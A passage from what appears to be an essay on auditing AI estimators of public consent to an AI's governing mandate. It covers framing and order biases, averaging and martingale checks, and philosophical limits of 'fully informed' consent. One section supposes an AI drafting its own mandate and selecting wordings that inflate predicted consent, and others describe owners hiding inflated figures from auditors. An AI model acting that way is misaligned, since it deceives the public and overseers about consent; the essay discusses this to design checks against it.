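The order of answer options can greatly affect how language models respond to surveys. *QSTN* (2025) describes an earlier study in which all nine models favoured an option more when it came last. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, chose the same option more than twenty times as often when it was last as when it was first. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the answer scale moved a small model's average responses by about a fifth of the scale's length, whereas order effects in human surveys are generally modest. Larger models tend to be less affected, but not always. *Anatomy of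 LLM Sycophancy* (2026) reports mostly small order effects, except in gpt-5-mini. That model moved by up to 23.3 points toward the last-listed option when it had to answer yes or no, but toward the first-listed option when it restated its view in its own words.

Models' moral judgments show similar problems. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic dilemmas, and then ran a second study with 490 people. Every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", so these models' decisions depended on how the question was worded even when the physical act was the same. People showed no such tendency, so the models were not simply reproducing a human framing effect. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that relabeling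 "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to change models' answers. They concluded that earlier findings about the models' moral views could not be upheld.

The most detailed study is by Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, who put twenty dilemmas to ten recent models in 1.35 million trials. Huang asked whether a model approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the course when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

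b = p₊ − p₋ and z = p₊ + p₋ − 1,

where b measures the pull of the answer format and z the model's underlying stance. Both run from −1 to 1. If a model endorses a course 30% of the time when that takes a "yes" and 90% of the time when it takes a "no", then b is −0.6 and z is 0.2. It leans heavily toward "no" as an answer while mildly favouring the course.

Calculating z is a kind of averaging. It is defensible here because the researcher has reversed one known factor and can expect its effect to reverse too. By contrast, nobody knows whether "delegating" and "losing" have equally strong effects in opposite directions.

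Even a balanced test can miss a bias. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had the largest apparent bias at −0.91, which combined a pull toward the word "no" (−0.70) with a pull toward the last option (−0.21). GPT-5.6 Luna, also without reasoning, had an apparent bias of only −0.08 and would have passed. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and balanced their order and meaning. Luna still leaned toward the affirmative verdict by 0.42, the largest such pull in the study. More reasoning reduced this pull to 0.22 but left the apparent bias about the same, so the yes/no test alone would have missed both the pull and its reduction.

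Huang also found that these effects were largest when a model was nearly undecided and tended to vanish when it strongly favored one answer. An auditor who tests only mandates that almost everyone would accept or reject could therefore mistake an unstable estimator for a stable one. Contested mandates are more useful tests because they are likely to be close cases.

These results concern the models' own verdicts on familiar dilemmas, and models may do better or worse at predicting what other people would accept. Consent predictions have the advantage of being numerical. When the models Huang tested rated each course of action on a numerical scale, their ratings typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent versions of the question, far less than the largest effects on yes/no answers. It also helped to let the models state their decisions in their own words and have other models classify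 them. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers that both scored.

### Choosing the wording that yields a yes

Interested parties have long chosen their words carefully. Tversky and Kahneman recount that when American shops wanted to pass on the cost of card payments, the credit-card industry asked for the price difference to be labelled a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge, because customers mind losing a discount less than paying a surcharge.

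An AI that drafts its own mandate could do the same on a much larger scale. Suppose the true share is 49%, and the estimator's predictions for different accurate wordings are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of six percentage points. If the AI tries twenty wordings and keeps the one with the highest prediction, that prediction will be about 60% on average. This can happen even when the chosen wording is accurate and the estimator is unbiased on average.

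Testing for description invariance is well suited to detecting whether a mandate's owner chose the wording that gave the highest predicted consent. The auditor writes twenty other wordings without seeing any results, then compares their predictions with the published one. If the owner's wording were no different in kind from the auditor's and had not been chosen for its result, it would have the highest predicted consent of the 21 only about one time in 21. Ranking highest is therefore a reason for suspicion, though a single case could be chance.

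The check cannot detect a bias that is present in every wording. *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?* (Li, Rettinger and Beyer, 2026) compares models' answers with a 2022 survey of France, Italy, Poland and Sweden, in which adults under 35 were lonelier on average than those aged 65 or over. Mistral Small 4, answering as a member of each age group, made the older group lonelier in France, Italy and Poland under all three introductory wordings tested. GPT-5.6 Terra made the same mistake in Italy and Poland. In Italy, younger people scored 0.89 points higher in the survey, on a scale from 3 to 9, while Mistral put older people 1.23 points higher. Rewording the prompt would not have revealed the error without the survey for comparison. An estimator could just as consistently overstate older people's willingness to let an AI run their hospitals.

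The check also means little if the estimator or its owner picks the wordings, because the owner may have published only those that produced similar predictions. It would be better to have supporters and opponents of the mandate each write descriptions, let either side strike out false statements, and publish the whole range of predictions.

An estimator can also pass by reducing every description to the same internal summary before it answers. This is sensible if the summary is accurate, but if it leaves out the two-thirds rule for withdrawal, every wording will produce the same inflated figure. The auditor should also make small edits that change the terms, such as replacing "two-thirds" with "nine-tenths". If the prediction stays at 64%, the estimator is probably ignoring the withdrawal rule.

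## Agreement between predictions for individuals and for the whole population

A prediction that 64% of adults would consent to a mandate is also a claim about individuals, since particular people have to make up the 64%. If pᵢ is the probability that person i would consent and the population has N members, the predicted share must be

s = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N.

This averaging rule follows from the laws of probability and holds whether or not people influence one another, so it supports a hard check.

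Suppose that half of the adults in the running example live in cities, 30% in towns and 20% in the countryside, and that the estimator gives these groups probabilities of consent of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. These predictions imply that 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.64, or 64%, of all adults would consent. If the owner announces 75%, the two figures differ by 11 percentage points, so at least one of them is off by at least 5.5 points.

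A census can settle whether the auditor used the wrong population shares, since with these predictions the total reaches 75% only if cities hold at least three-quarters of all adults. The owner would have a better reply if 75% were the most likely share of adults who would consent, rather than the average. For example, the estimator might assign an 80% chance that the full dossier contains nothing alarming, in which case 75% would consent, and a 20% chance that it reveals a serious flaw, in which case only 20% would. The average is then 64%. Only the average has to match the individual predictions, so the auditor should ask for it.

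The predicted probability that a person would consent also depends on the information given to the estimator. The estimator may give 0.8 for someone described only as a city resident and 0.5 for the same person when the description adds that she is a nurse, and both can be right. But its probabilities for nurses and for other city residents, weighted by the size of each group, must still average to 0.8.

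### Right totals with the wrong people

Predictions can pass the check and still be seriously wrong. If the estimator had predicted 0.5 for cities, 0.9 for towns and 0.6 for the countryside, the total would still be 64%. If the original predictions are correct, this new set misses consenting city residents who make up 15% of all adults, and wrongly counts the same number of people in the towns and the countryside as consenting.

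A pollster who made these errors would still forecast the referendum correctly, because only the total counts. But a city resident's willingness gives nobody permission to govern a farmer. Unlike a referendum, a prediction gives the farmer no vote, so it can have force for her only if she herself would have agreed. The errors could also change where the mandate applies. If it exempted regions where most people would refuse, the countryside would be exempt under the original predictions but not under the new ones.

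An estimator that gives every adult a probability of 0.64 also passes this check. That may be the best anyone can do without knowing more about each person, but it gives no particular reason to think that the farmer would consent.

Simulated survey respondents often match the population as a whole but predict individuals poorly. *Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a South Korean survey in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of true and false claims about COVID-19 on a four-point scale. One method gave a language model each person's profile and a few other people's answers as examples. Its average ratings were 2.02 for false claims and 3.13 for true ones, compared with 2.04 and 3.13 in the survey. But its predictions of how well each person told true claims from false ones correlated at only 0.27 with the real scores.

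Errors can also be concentrated in particular groups. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer. Jev predicted that 61% of Americans would see men and women as similar in workplace abilities, compared with 63% in the survey. Among men who described themselves as having traditional values, it predicted 16%, compared with 56% in the survey.

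*When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. It gave four models the demographic profiles of real respondents and asked them to predict each person's answers to ten questions from the US General Social Survey and sixteen from the World Values Survey, which covered 63 countries. It also built a lookup table that returned the most common answer among real people with similar characteristics.

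| | US attitudes | Values in 63 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Models giving a single answer, share correct | 50–59% | 17–25% |
| Lookup table, share correct | 59% | 39% |

No model beat the lookup table on either survey, even when the researchers asked for probabilities and counted the most probable answer as the prediction. The models predicted the totals much better, at least when they gave probabilities. On a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for completely different ones, the gap between simulated and real totals was 0.011 to 0.023 for the American questions. For the values questions, it was about 0.04 among the models that returned usable answers. These measures are not on the same scale as the share of correct answers, but the lookup table provides a baseline for the individual results, because a model that does no better than the table adds nothing to what the person's demographics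 already reveal.

Individual predictions can be more useful when a model has learned from people's actual choices. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo, in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made between pairs of policies during Brazil's 2022 election. They tested six models, all now old. After training on half of the volunteers, the best model correctly predicted 77% of the other half's choices, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were generally more accurate than assuming that everyone prefers the proposals of the candidate on their own political side, but all six predicted liberals' choices better than those of conservatives or centrists.

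### Simulated respondents who do not add up

Li, Li and Qiu (2025) tested the averaging rule directly in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*. They looked for what they call structural consistency, which requires a model's answers to be accurate for both broad and narrow groups, and the answers for narrow groups to average to the answer for the broad group that contains them. Real surveys meet the averaging requirement automatically. For example, the figure for women is the weighted average of the figures for women of each race, because both count the same people.

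The researchers asked GPT-4 and three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 two questions from a 2020 American election survey, one about abortion law and one about unauthorized immigrants. Each model answered first with no description of the respondent, then as a person of a given sex, and then with race, education and religion added in turn. The researchers weighted the answers for the narrow groups by group size and compared the totals.

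On abortion, the totals did not match for any model. When given three characteristics or fewer, GPT-4 and the largest Llama mostly answered that a woman should always be able to obtain an abortion. When religion was included, their most common answer became that abortion should be allowed only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the woman's life. The chance that GPT-4's answer for a woman would match a real woman's was about 50% when the model was given only her sex, but about 35% when the researchers calculated it from the narrow groups. A consent estimator with this fault would give different estimates of the national share who consent depending on how finely the auditor divided the population.

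Li and colleagues suggest that models are prone to give the most common answer because training rewards correct guesses. Suppose that 64% of people would consent and a model must guess a random person's answer. If it guesses "yes" with probability q, its chance of being right is

0.64q + 0.36(1 − q),

which is highest when q = 1. Always guessing "yes" is right 64% of the time, while guessing "yes" for 64% of people is right only 54% of the time. The best strategy for guessing individual answers therefore produces a population in which everybody consents. This remains a hypothesis about how training affects the models, although it fits the finding that the smallest Llama was often less accurate but gave more varied answers.

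The same mechanism can inflate a headline figure even when nobody intends to deceive. If an estimator records the more likely answer for each person in the running example, it records everyone in the cities and towns as a "yes" and everyone in the countryside as a "no". This gives a total of 80% "yes", although the underlying probabilities average 64%.

*Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) found a similar effect when simulated respondents ticked items on a checklist. In an American survey, 22.1% of respondents had visited an emergency room, but two of five models produced no simulated respondent who had. Asking the models for the probability of each tick instead reduced the average error by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points in all eight comparisons on two American checklists. An auditor should likewise collect probabilities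 of consent, because a minority who would refuse can disappear from the results when each simulated person has to give one answer.

When the totals disagree, the headline figure may be the more accurate one. Doudkin found that asking a model directly what share of the population would tick each item gave an average error of 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for adding up the simulated respondents' ticks, and it was better in all nine comparisons. Doudkin's company has a commercial interest in simulated panels, but this result counts against the usual way of validating them, because a model can match published totals without simulating anybody. The advantage of asking directly did not extend to three narrow demographic groups whose results were unpublished. For those groups, repeating the national figures was on average more accurate than either method.

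### Whether everyone would consent

Some mandates need the consent of everyone they affect. Suppose an AI may run a care home only if all 100 residents consent, and the estimator gives each resident a 99% probability of consenting. The averaging rule then sets the expected share of residents who would consent at 99%, but it doesn't determine the probability that all 100 would.

If the residents' decisions are independent, that chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If they would all refuse for the same reason, such as a flaw in the plan that has a 1% chance of existing, it is 99%. It could also be zero, if exactly one resident would refuse in every case and each is equally likely to be that person. In general,

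max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(everyone consents) ≤ min pᵢ.

The lower limit on the probability that everyone consents is one minus the sum of each person's chance of refusing. The upper limit is the most reluctant person's chance of consenting, since everyone cannot consent unless that person does. An owner who infers "they would almost certainly all agree" from "each resident is 99% likely to agree" has assumed that the residents' refusals nearly always coincide.

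To estimate the chance of unanimity, an estimator has to predict combinations of answers, and an auditor can check these predictions too. The auditor can ask for the probability that Ann consents and the probability that Bill consents given that Ann does, then multiply them. Starting with Bill must give the same result. Wu and Xiao applied this test to combinations of survey answers from the same person. In both cases they tried, reversing the order changed the predicted combinations, so at least one of the orders gave wrong predictions. They point out that close agreement may mean only that both orders produce the same error.

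### Agreement on every clause but not on the whole

The same gap between separate figures and combinations appears when a mandate has several clauses. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have studied a problem of this kind, the discursive dilemma, in which majorities can accept each of several propositions but reject what follows from them together. In the version for mandates, three adults consider three clauses, and each will accept the mandate only if she accepts every clause.

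| | AI runs hospitals | AI runs police | Two-thirds vote to revoke | Whole mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Beth | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Carol | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Share accepting | 67% | 67% | 67% | 0% |

If an estimator predicted every answer in the first three columns correctly, its figure for each clause would pass the averaging check. But an owner who then announced that two-thirds of people accept the mandate would be wrong, because nobody accepts it.

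The limits for unanimity also apply here, with clauses in place of people. If 95% of adults accept each of ten clauses, the share who accept all ten could be from 50% to 95%, and would be about 60% if the answers were independent. The share who would accept the whole mandate may be higher than the share who accept every clause, since people can accept a package that contains a clause they would refuse on its own. Each person's answer to the whole mandate therefore has to be predicted directly, because it can't be calculated from the separate clauses.

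### Publics that are too coherent

Simulated publics tend to hide this kind of disagreement. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026) tested three models by giving them the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents. The simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. Party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers as among real people, and opinions within each party varied too little. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most recent closed model in the study, was the most extreme on every measure, although it was tested on only one survey and answered all the questions at once.

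This excess coherence can make a mandate with several clauses appear to have support that it lacks. An overly coherent simulation of Ann, Beth and Carol might have two of them accept every clause and the third reject every clause. Each clause would still get 67% support, but so would the whole mandate, which none of the three actually supports.

Excess uniformity can also make the averaging check easier to pass, because when every group gives the same answer, the total is the same however the auditor divides the population. In Li and colleagues' study, the models' answers on immigration did much better on this check than their answers on abortion. But GPT-4 and the two larger Llamas gave one answer a probability above 95% in nearly every narrow group, while only about 30% of the groups in the real survey were so uniform. That 30% is probably an overestimate, because the survey averaged only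 about 16 respondents per group, and so few people can easily agree by chance.

A model's answers can vary too little within groups and differ too much between them. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. An estimator with this fault might predict that a city resident will almost certainly consent and a farmer will almost certainly refuse, when each is about equally likely to do either.

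An auditor can therefore compare the variety in an estimator's predictions with the variety in real surveys on similar subjects. A mismatch is not conclusive, because the estimator's owner may reply that fully informed adults would be more coherent than ordinary respondents, and political scientists do find that people who follow politics have more coherent opinions. But the owner should first show that the estimator reproduces the less coherent opinions people hold now.

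Correcting the totals does not by itself correct the individual predictions. After Bang and colleagues adjusted each question's total to match the real one, the correlations between unrelated issues in one survey were still 1.5 times the human level for one model and 2.4 times for another. Adding randomness lowered the correlations but made the simulated people change their minds too often. In one model, they switched sides between two askings in 15% to 18% of cases, compared with 8% for real people asked ten days apart. The auditor should therefore ask each simulated person the same question twice to check whether the variety comes from stable differences between people. Having the simulated adults debate the mandate first might not restore the missing variety, because the same model would produce all their arguments.

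### How an owner could hide an inflated headline

The averaging check is most useful against an owner who inflates only the national figure. As with other linked questions, the auditor should put the national and group questions to separate copies of the estimator. The auditor should also choose the groups after the owner has published the national figure. The auditor might divide adults by region, then by age, then by occupation, and the group figures in each division must average to the same national figure. An owner who invented the 75% would need to have inflated group figures ready for every division.

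The owner can easily pass this check by inflating the predictions equally at every level. Adding 11 points to every group gives 0.91 for cities, 0.71 for towns and 0.41 for the countryside, which average exactly 75% across the population. But the owner then has to publish a figure for the countryside, and the people who live there may be better placed to dispute it than a figure for the whole country.

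## How predicted consent should respond to added information

Learning more about a mandate can make people more or less likely to consent, so a test should not require predicted consent to rise with added information. If an audit finds that the hospital software fails during power cuts, people who read the audit have a new reason to refuse, and a good estimator will lower its prediction. When people in the countryside dispute a published figure, the AI's owner can answer that they would consent if they knew more, but that will only sometimes be true.

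Three conditions can replace the false rule. The dominance condition concerns changes that make a mandate better. The expected-evidence condition concerns which way an estimate moves on average as the estimator learns more, and the movement condition concerns how far it moves.

### Adding a right of exit

Dominance requires that if a change makes a mandate better for a person by her own values, it should not lower the predicted probability that she consents. If mandate m′ is at least as good for person i as mandate m, and refusing would leave her with the same alternative in both cases, then

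pᵢ(m′) ≥ pᵢ(m).

If the change leaves nobody worse off, the predicted share who would consent should not fall either. As in the bail test, the auditor only needs to know which way the answer may move.

Suppose the auditor adds a right of exit to the twenty-year mandate, so that any adult may leave the AI's services at any time and use comparable human-run ones at no cost. The estimator's prediction of consent then falls from 64% to 58%. This looks like a mistake, because nobody has to use the new right and it is hard to see how it could make the mandate worse.

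Yet some people could have good reasons to refuse the new version. If many healthy adults leave, the AI's hospitals may lose funding, which would hurt people who never wanted to leave. Someone who distrusts her own impatience may prefer not to have the option of leaving, like a smoker who asks a friend to hide the cigarettes. Others may expect their families to pressure them to leave. Some may take the right to leave as a sign that the designers expect trouble, although full information would remove that reason.

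The auditor can remove most of these reasons by giving the right of exit to only one person, leaving everyone else's terms alone, and letting her give up the right in private before the mandate begins. Other people's departures are then the same whether or not she has the right, and she can bind herself if she wants to. A lower prediction is now much harder to defend, though she might still object to a privilege that her neighbours lack. Dominance is a hard check if the change is better by her values, but the auditor usually has to guess those values, so in practice it is a soft check.

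Passing the dominance check proves little, because the check only catches predicted consent that falls when the terms improve. An estimator that predicts 64% for every proposal passes. So does one that jumps to 90% when the owner adds a right of exit with six years' notice, which is too small an improvement to justify the jump.

### Today's estimate as an average of later ones

Suppose the estimator gives a probability of 0.6 that a particular nurse would consent if fully informed. An independent safety audit will come out next month. The estimator assigns equal probability to a good report and a bad one, and it would raise its estimate to 0.8 after a good report and lower it to 0.4 after a bad one. These figures are consistent because 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6.

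The expected-evidence condition requires this of every estimate. If p₀ is today's estimate of the fully informed verdict and p₁ is the estimate after the next disclosure, then

E[p₁ | p₀] = p₀,

where E stands for the average over everything the disclosure might contain. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. The condition follows from the laws of probability, so it supports a hard check. If the chance of a good report were 70%, the average would be 0.68, and the estimator should already be saying 0.68. An estimator that expects the next report to raise its estimate has no reason to wait for the report.

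The condition applies to successive estimates of one fixed verdict, not to support among real voters, which can rise predictably as they learn about a mandate. Suppose the owner publishes the dossier in chapters, and the estimate of what people would say *after reading all of it* climbs from 50% to 55% and then to 64%. If such rises happen regularly, the owner can't explain them by saying that people are learning, because the 50% was already a prediction of what people would say after reading everything.

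An AI that wrote the dossier learns nothing when a chapter is published, so publication alone should not change its estimate of the fully informed verdict. It may learn something from how readers react, but on average those reactions should lower the estimate about as much as they raise it.

An auditor can test the condition before any disclosure by prompting separate copies of the estimator for today's estimate, the probability of a good report, and the estimates that would follow a good report and a bad one. If these values are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4, at least one is wrong, because the last three imply that today's estimate should be 0.68. This tests only the estimator's predictions of its own updates, so the auditor should also record how its estimates change after real disclosures.

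A single rise does not show that the estimate is flawed, since a proper estimate often rises. If 100 independent disclosures each move the estimate by about 0.2, the average change has a standard error of 0.02, so an average rise of 0.05 or more would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The disclosures have to be independent because a hospital scandal that affects all 100 mandates is closer to one piece of evidence than to 100.

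### How far an estimate should move

An average change of zero can hide errors that cancel. An estimator might always be too confident at first and then retreat toward 50%, falling when it starts high and rising when it starts low. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a condition that can detect this. They measure movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability over time, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at certainty. On average, movement must equal the reduction in uncertainty, so people who keep changing their minds should, on average, be becoming more certain.

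In the nurse's case, the estimate moves by 0.2 in either direction, so movement is 0.2² = 0.04. Uncertainty starts at 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. It falls to 0.16 after a good report and stays at 0.24 after a bad one, which averages 0.20. The expected reduction is therefore also 0.04.

For a single revision, the difference between the two quantities simplifies to

movement − reduction = (2p₀ − 1)(p₀ − p₁).

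The movement condition follows from the expected-evidence condition, because if the expected change is zero at every starting estimate, the right-hand side also averages zero. Testing it separately is still useful because it weights the changes differently. The table compares the two tests on six patterns of revision. Where a pattern has two cases, each occurs equally often.

| Pattern | Average change | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty |
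|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 becomes 0.8 or 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 always becomes 0.7, and 0.2 always becomes 0.3 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| 0.5 always becomes 0.75 | +0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
| 0.6 always becomes 0.7, and 0.4 always becomes 0.5 | +0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 becomes 0.95 or 0.55 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 stays at 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimator that retreats toward 50% passes on average change but fails on movement. The third and fourth patterns are more tempting for an owner who wants a yes, and the movement test misses both. In a 2019 draft of their article, Augenblick and Rabin note that their test cannot reject a set of moves from 1/2 to 3/4, and that other tests are better at finding drift toward a particular answer. The fourth pattern is a steady ten-point drift toward yes, which the movement test misses because the errors above and below 50% cancel. This drift shows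 up immediately in the average change, so an auditor who suspects a slant should check the average change first.

Neither test finds the fault in the last two rows. In the fifth, the owner has added 0.15 to every one of the nurse's estimates, before and after the audit, so the revisions still look perfect. In the sixth, the estimate never changes, and it can pass indefinitely because no label will ever show that it is wrong. The auditor can at least give the estimator a discovery that should obviously matter, such as the failures during power cuts, and ask why the estimate has not changed.

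People often fail the movement test. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 forecasters who predicted nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Forecasters who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, price movement nearly matched the reduction in uncertainty after they removed very rapid changes, which probably reflected trading noise.

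Augenblick and Rabin's rule of thumb is to use the test only when the squared changes in a dataset add up to a movement of at least 3, which takes 75 changes of 0.2. The test can sometimes show that an estimator is flawed from a single question, but an estimate that starts at 0.5 would need a total movement above 2.69. That takes about 68 changes of 0.2, more than most mandates will generate.

A predicted share also needs different arithmetic from a probability that one person consents. "64% of adults" estimates a quantity, so the expected movement must equal the expected reduction in variance. If the estimator's uncertainty about the share has a standard deviation of ten percentage points before a disclosure and six after it, the variance falls from 0.0100 to 0.0036. The expected movement is then 0.0064, which corresponds to a typical revision of eight points. An auditor who used 0.64 ×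 0.36 = 0.23 as the starting uncertainty would accept far larger revisions. The estimator therefore has to report its uncertainty about the share as well as the share itself.

### Language models that reinforce their first opinion

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether language models revise their opinions in predictable directions while they reason. Six models worked on forecasting questions, on disputed opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and on whether a conference should accept a paper. Another model read each step of the reasoning and scored the belief it expressed from 0 to 1. The researchers then fitted a line across questions:

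change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief.

The Martingale Score is the slope, β₁, and it should be zero. A positive slope means that the more strongly a model believes something at the start, the more that belief later rises relative to its other beliefs.

When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, subject and instructions. It averaged 0.037 on forecasts, 0.086 on conference papers and 0.103 on disputed opinions. At a slope of 0.103, a belief that starts ten points higher gains about one extra point with each step of reasoning, and these gains accumulate. Telling the models to think critically hardly helped. The overall average was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, no slope differed reliably from zero, but the estimates were so imprecise that even a slope of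 −0.093 could have been due to chance.

These models are now old, but they did worst on disputed questions of value, and whether people would accept an AI's authority is one of those questions. The scoring might explain part of the result. Random scoring errors would lower the slope, because a belief that the scoring model overrated at first would tend to appear to fall later. But a scoring model that wrongly rated longer arguments as more confident could raise it. He et al. found correlations of 0.72 to 0.88 between their main scoring model's ratings and those of three other models and two people, but all of them could share this bias.

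The Martingale Score also misses uniform shifts in belief, which matter for consent. If an estimator added 0.05 to every belief, the slope would be exactly zero and the whole drift would appear in the intercept, β₀. An auditor who uses the method should therefore report the average change alongside the slope.

He and colleagues tested only the models' own reasoning, whereas an audit report adds outside evidence. But they cite an experiment by Linlu Qiu and others in which language models failed to update their beliefs about a user's preferences over several exchanges as Bayesian reasoning requires. Predicting consent involves much the same task.

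### Whether the order of disclosure should matter

If two people start with the same beliefs and learn the same facts, they should reach the same estimate, whichever fact they learn first. The probability that the nurse would consent, given both the hospital audit and the police audit, does not depend on the order of the audits. An auditor can therefore give both documents to two copies of the estimator, in opposite orders, and compare the final predictions.

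The order of disclosure can itself carry information. If the AI's owner chose to release the hospital audit first, a shrewd reader might suspect that the police audit is worse. The auditor can prevent this by choosing the order at random and telling the estimator so. Some models of belief revision also assume less than Bayesian reasoning. Zhao, in *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, considers someone who learns only that one event is at least as likely as another and who may have no prior view of what she was likely to be told. Zhao requires that order not matter when the pieces of information neither reinforce nor contradict each other. Disclosures about unrelated matters, such as hospital waiting times and police radios, are therefore the clearest tests of whether order wrongly affects a prediction.

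A prediction of consent should not depend on the order in which the estimator receives its evidence, but it may depend on the order in which the imagined citizens read theirs. Someone who first reads that the AI would shorten the wait for cancer treatment may then read the chapter on police surveillance more leniently. An estimator could therefore predict 64% consent if people read about hospitals first and 52% if they read about the police first, and both predictions could be correct. A deliberative poll that randomly assigned the reading order could test whether real people behave as predicted.

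If people do respond to order, the effect may not be noise that should be averaged out. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes testing which ice cream a person likes best by varying the order of the flavours, so that, for example, toothpaste does not always spoil the same one. That makes sense because toothpaste gives the taster a false impression of the flavour. It is less clear that reading about hospitals first gives anyone a false impression of an AI police force.

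Sobel was answering David Enoch, who compared idealizing a person's desires to charging a watch's battery. Charging the watch makes it more reliable only because the time does not depend on the watch. If the watch determined the time, it could never be wrong. By the same reasoning, if fully informed consent is just whatever people say at the end of some procedure, neither order of reading the information can distort it. Sobel replied that the purpose of information is instead to show people what an option would really be like. The auditor can therefore judge an order bad if it leaves readers with a false picture of life under the AI, but two orders could leave readers with equally accurate pictures and opposite verdicts.

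### Doubts about a single fully informed standpoint

Some philosophers doubt that any single standpoint counts as fully informed. They were criticizing the view that something is good for a person if she would want it if fully informed, but much of their criticism also applies to consent.

Richard Brandt proposed one such theory. According to *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988), it requires a person to represent to herself, "repeatedly and vividly", every available fact that could have a specific effect on her desires. This is more definite than "fully informed", but it doesn't specify what counts as vivid. A voter could read that the AI's hospitals would have 200 fewer deaths a year, or watch a film about one patient the AI failed. Both could be accurate, but the film might move her far more.

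David Sobel raised four objections to full-information theories in 1994, long before he defended idealization. In a LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author explain them and ask whether they also undermine Yudkowsky's extrapolated volition. The first objection, "too many voices", is that a person's outlook changes, so her informed self at 30 may disagree with her informed self at 50, and a twenty-year mandate would have to satisfy both.

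Two more objections start from Sobel's claims that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can bias how a person experiences another. An idealized person would therefore have to live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Sobel objects that suddenly remembering a life may be very unlike having lived it, and that the process might drive her mad. His last objection is that she might find her ordinary self so limited that she would judge it better off dead. A milder form of this bias would help an AI seeking authority, because a greatly improved citizen might see her ordinary self as unfit to manage her own affairs and gladly consent to a guardian.

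Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that the idea of a fully informed adviser is incoherent. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness. To appreciate either life fully, a normal person must already be a certain sort of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no settled character on which to base a preference. Rosati also argued that a person may not care what her adviser wants, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate dessert because an imaginary version of herself who loves chocolate would order it.

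Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, accepts the argument that nobody can occupy conflicting points of view at once, at least against the theory as its defenders usually state it. He adds a case in which a person's fully informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but do not require. The convert wants his actual self to convert too, but his actual self can reasonably decline. Similarly, years of study could give a citizen a deep faith in the AI's judgment that the evidence permitted but did not require. She would have been just as well informed if the same study had left her a sceptic.

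Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that the adviser is hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also suggests defining full information as everything the person herself is capable of knowing, which Rosati might accept. The LessWrong post borrows Bostrom's idea of a parliament, in which many versions of a person, extrapolated from different times and along different paths, vote and trade with one another. According to the post, this avoids the first three of Sobel's objections. The post also points out that, unlike a definition of value, a method for learning roughly what someone values need not give a clear answer in every case. Philosophers still disagree about such theories. *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (Fumagalli 2025) offers a qualified defence.

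For consent predictions, limiting the information is the more useful reply, because a person can spend a week studying a dossier without having to live several lives. A parliament of informed versions of the person helps less, because someone has to choose its members. If 55 of 100 informed versions of a voter would say yes, an estimate of 0.55 is justified only if there is a good reason to include those 100, and the AI's owner would have an incentive to suggest others.

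The objections are also stronger for some mandates than for others. Letting an AI schedule hospital appointments for six months would hardly change what people value. Twenty years of AI administration might change it, and adults who grew up under that administration could approve of it for reasons that today's voters would find alien.

If the critics are right about such a mandate, predictions that change with reading order may show that there is no single informed verdict to predict. Suppose a poll that randomizes reading order confirms the predictions of 64% and 52%. The estimator was then right about both groups, but it would be a mistake to publish 64% as *the* informed verdict when the evidence supports a range at least 12 points wide. If the poll finds no such gap, the predicted gap is an error and should count against the estimator.

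### Choosing which facts count

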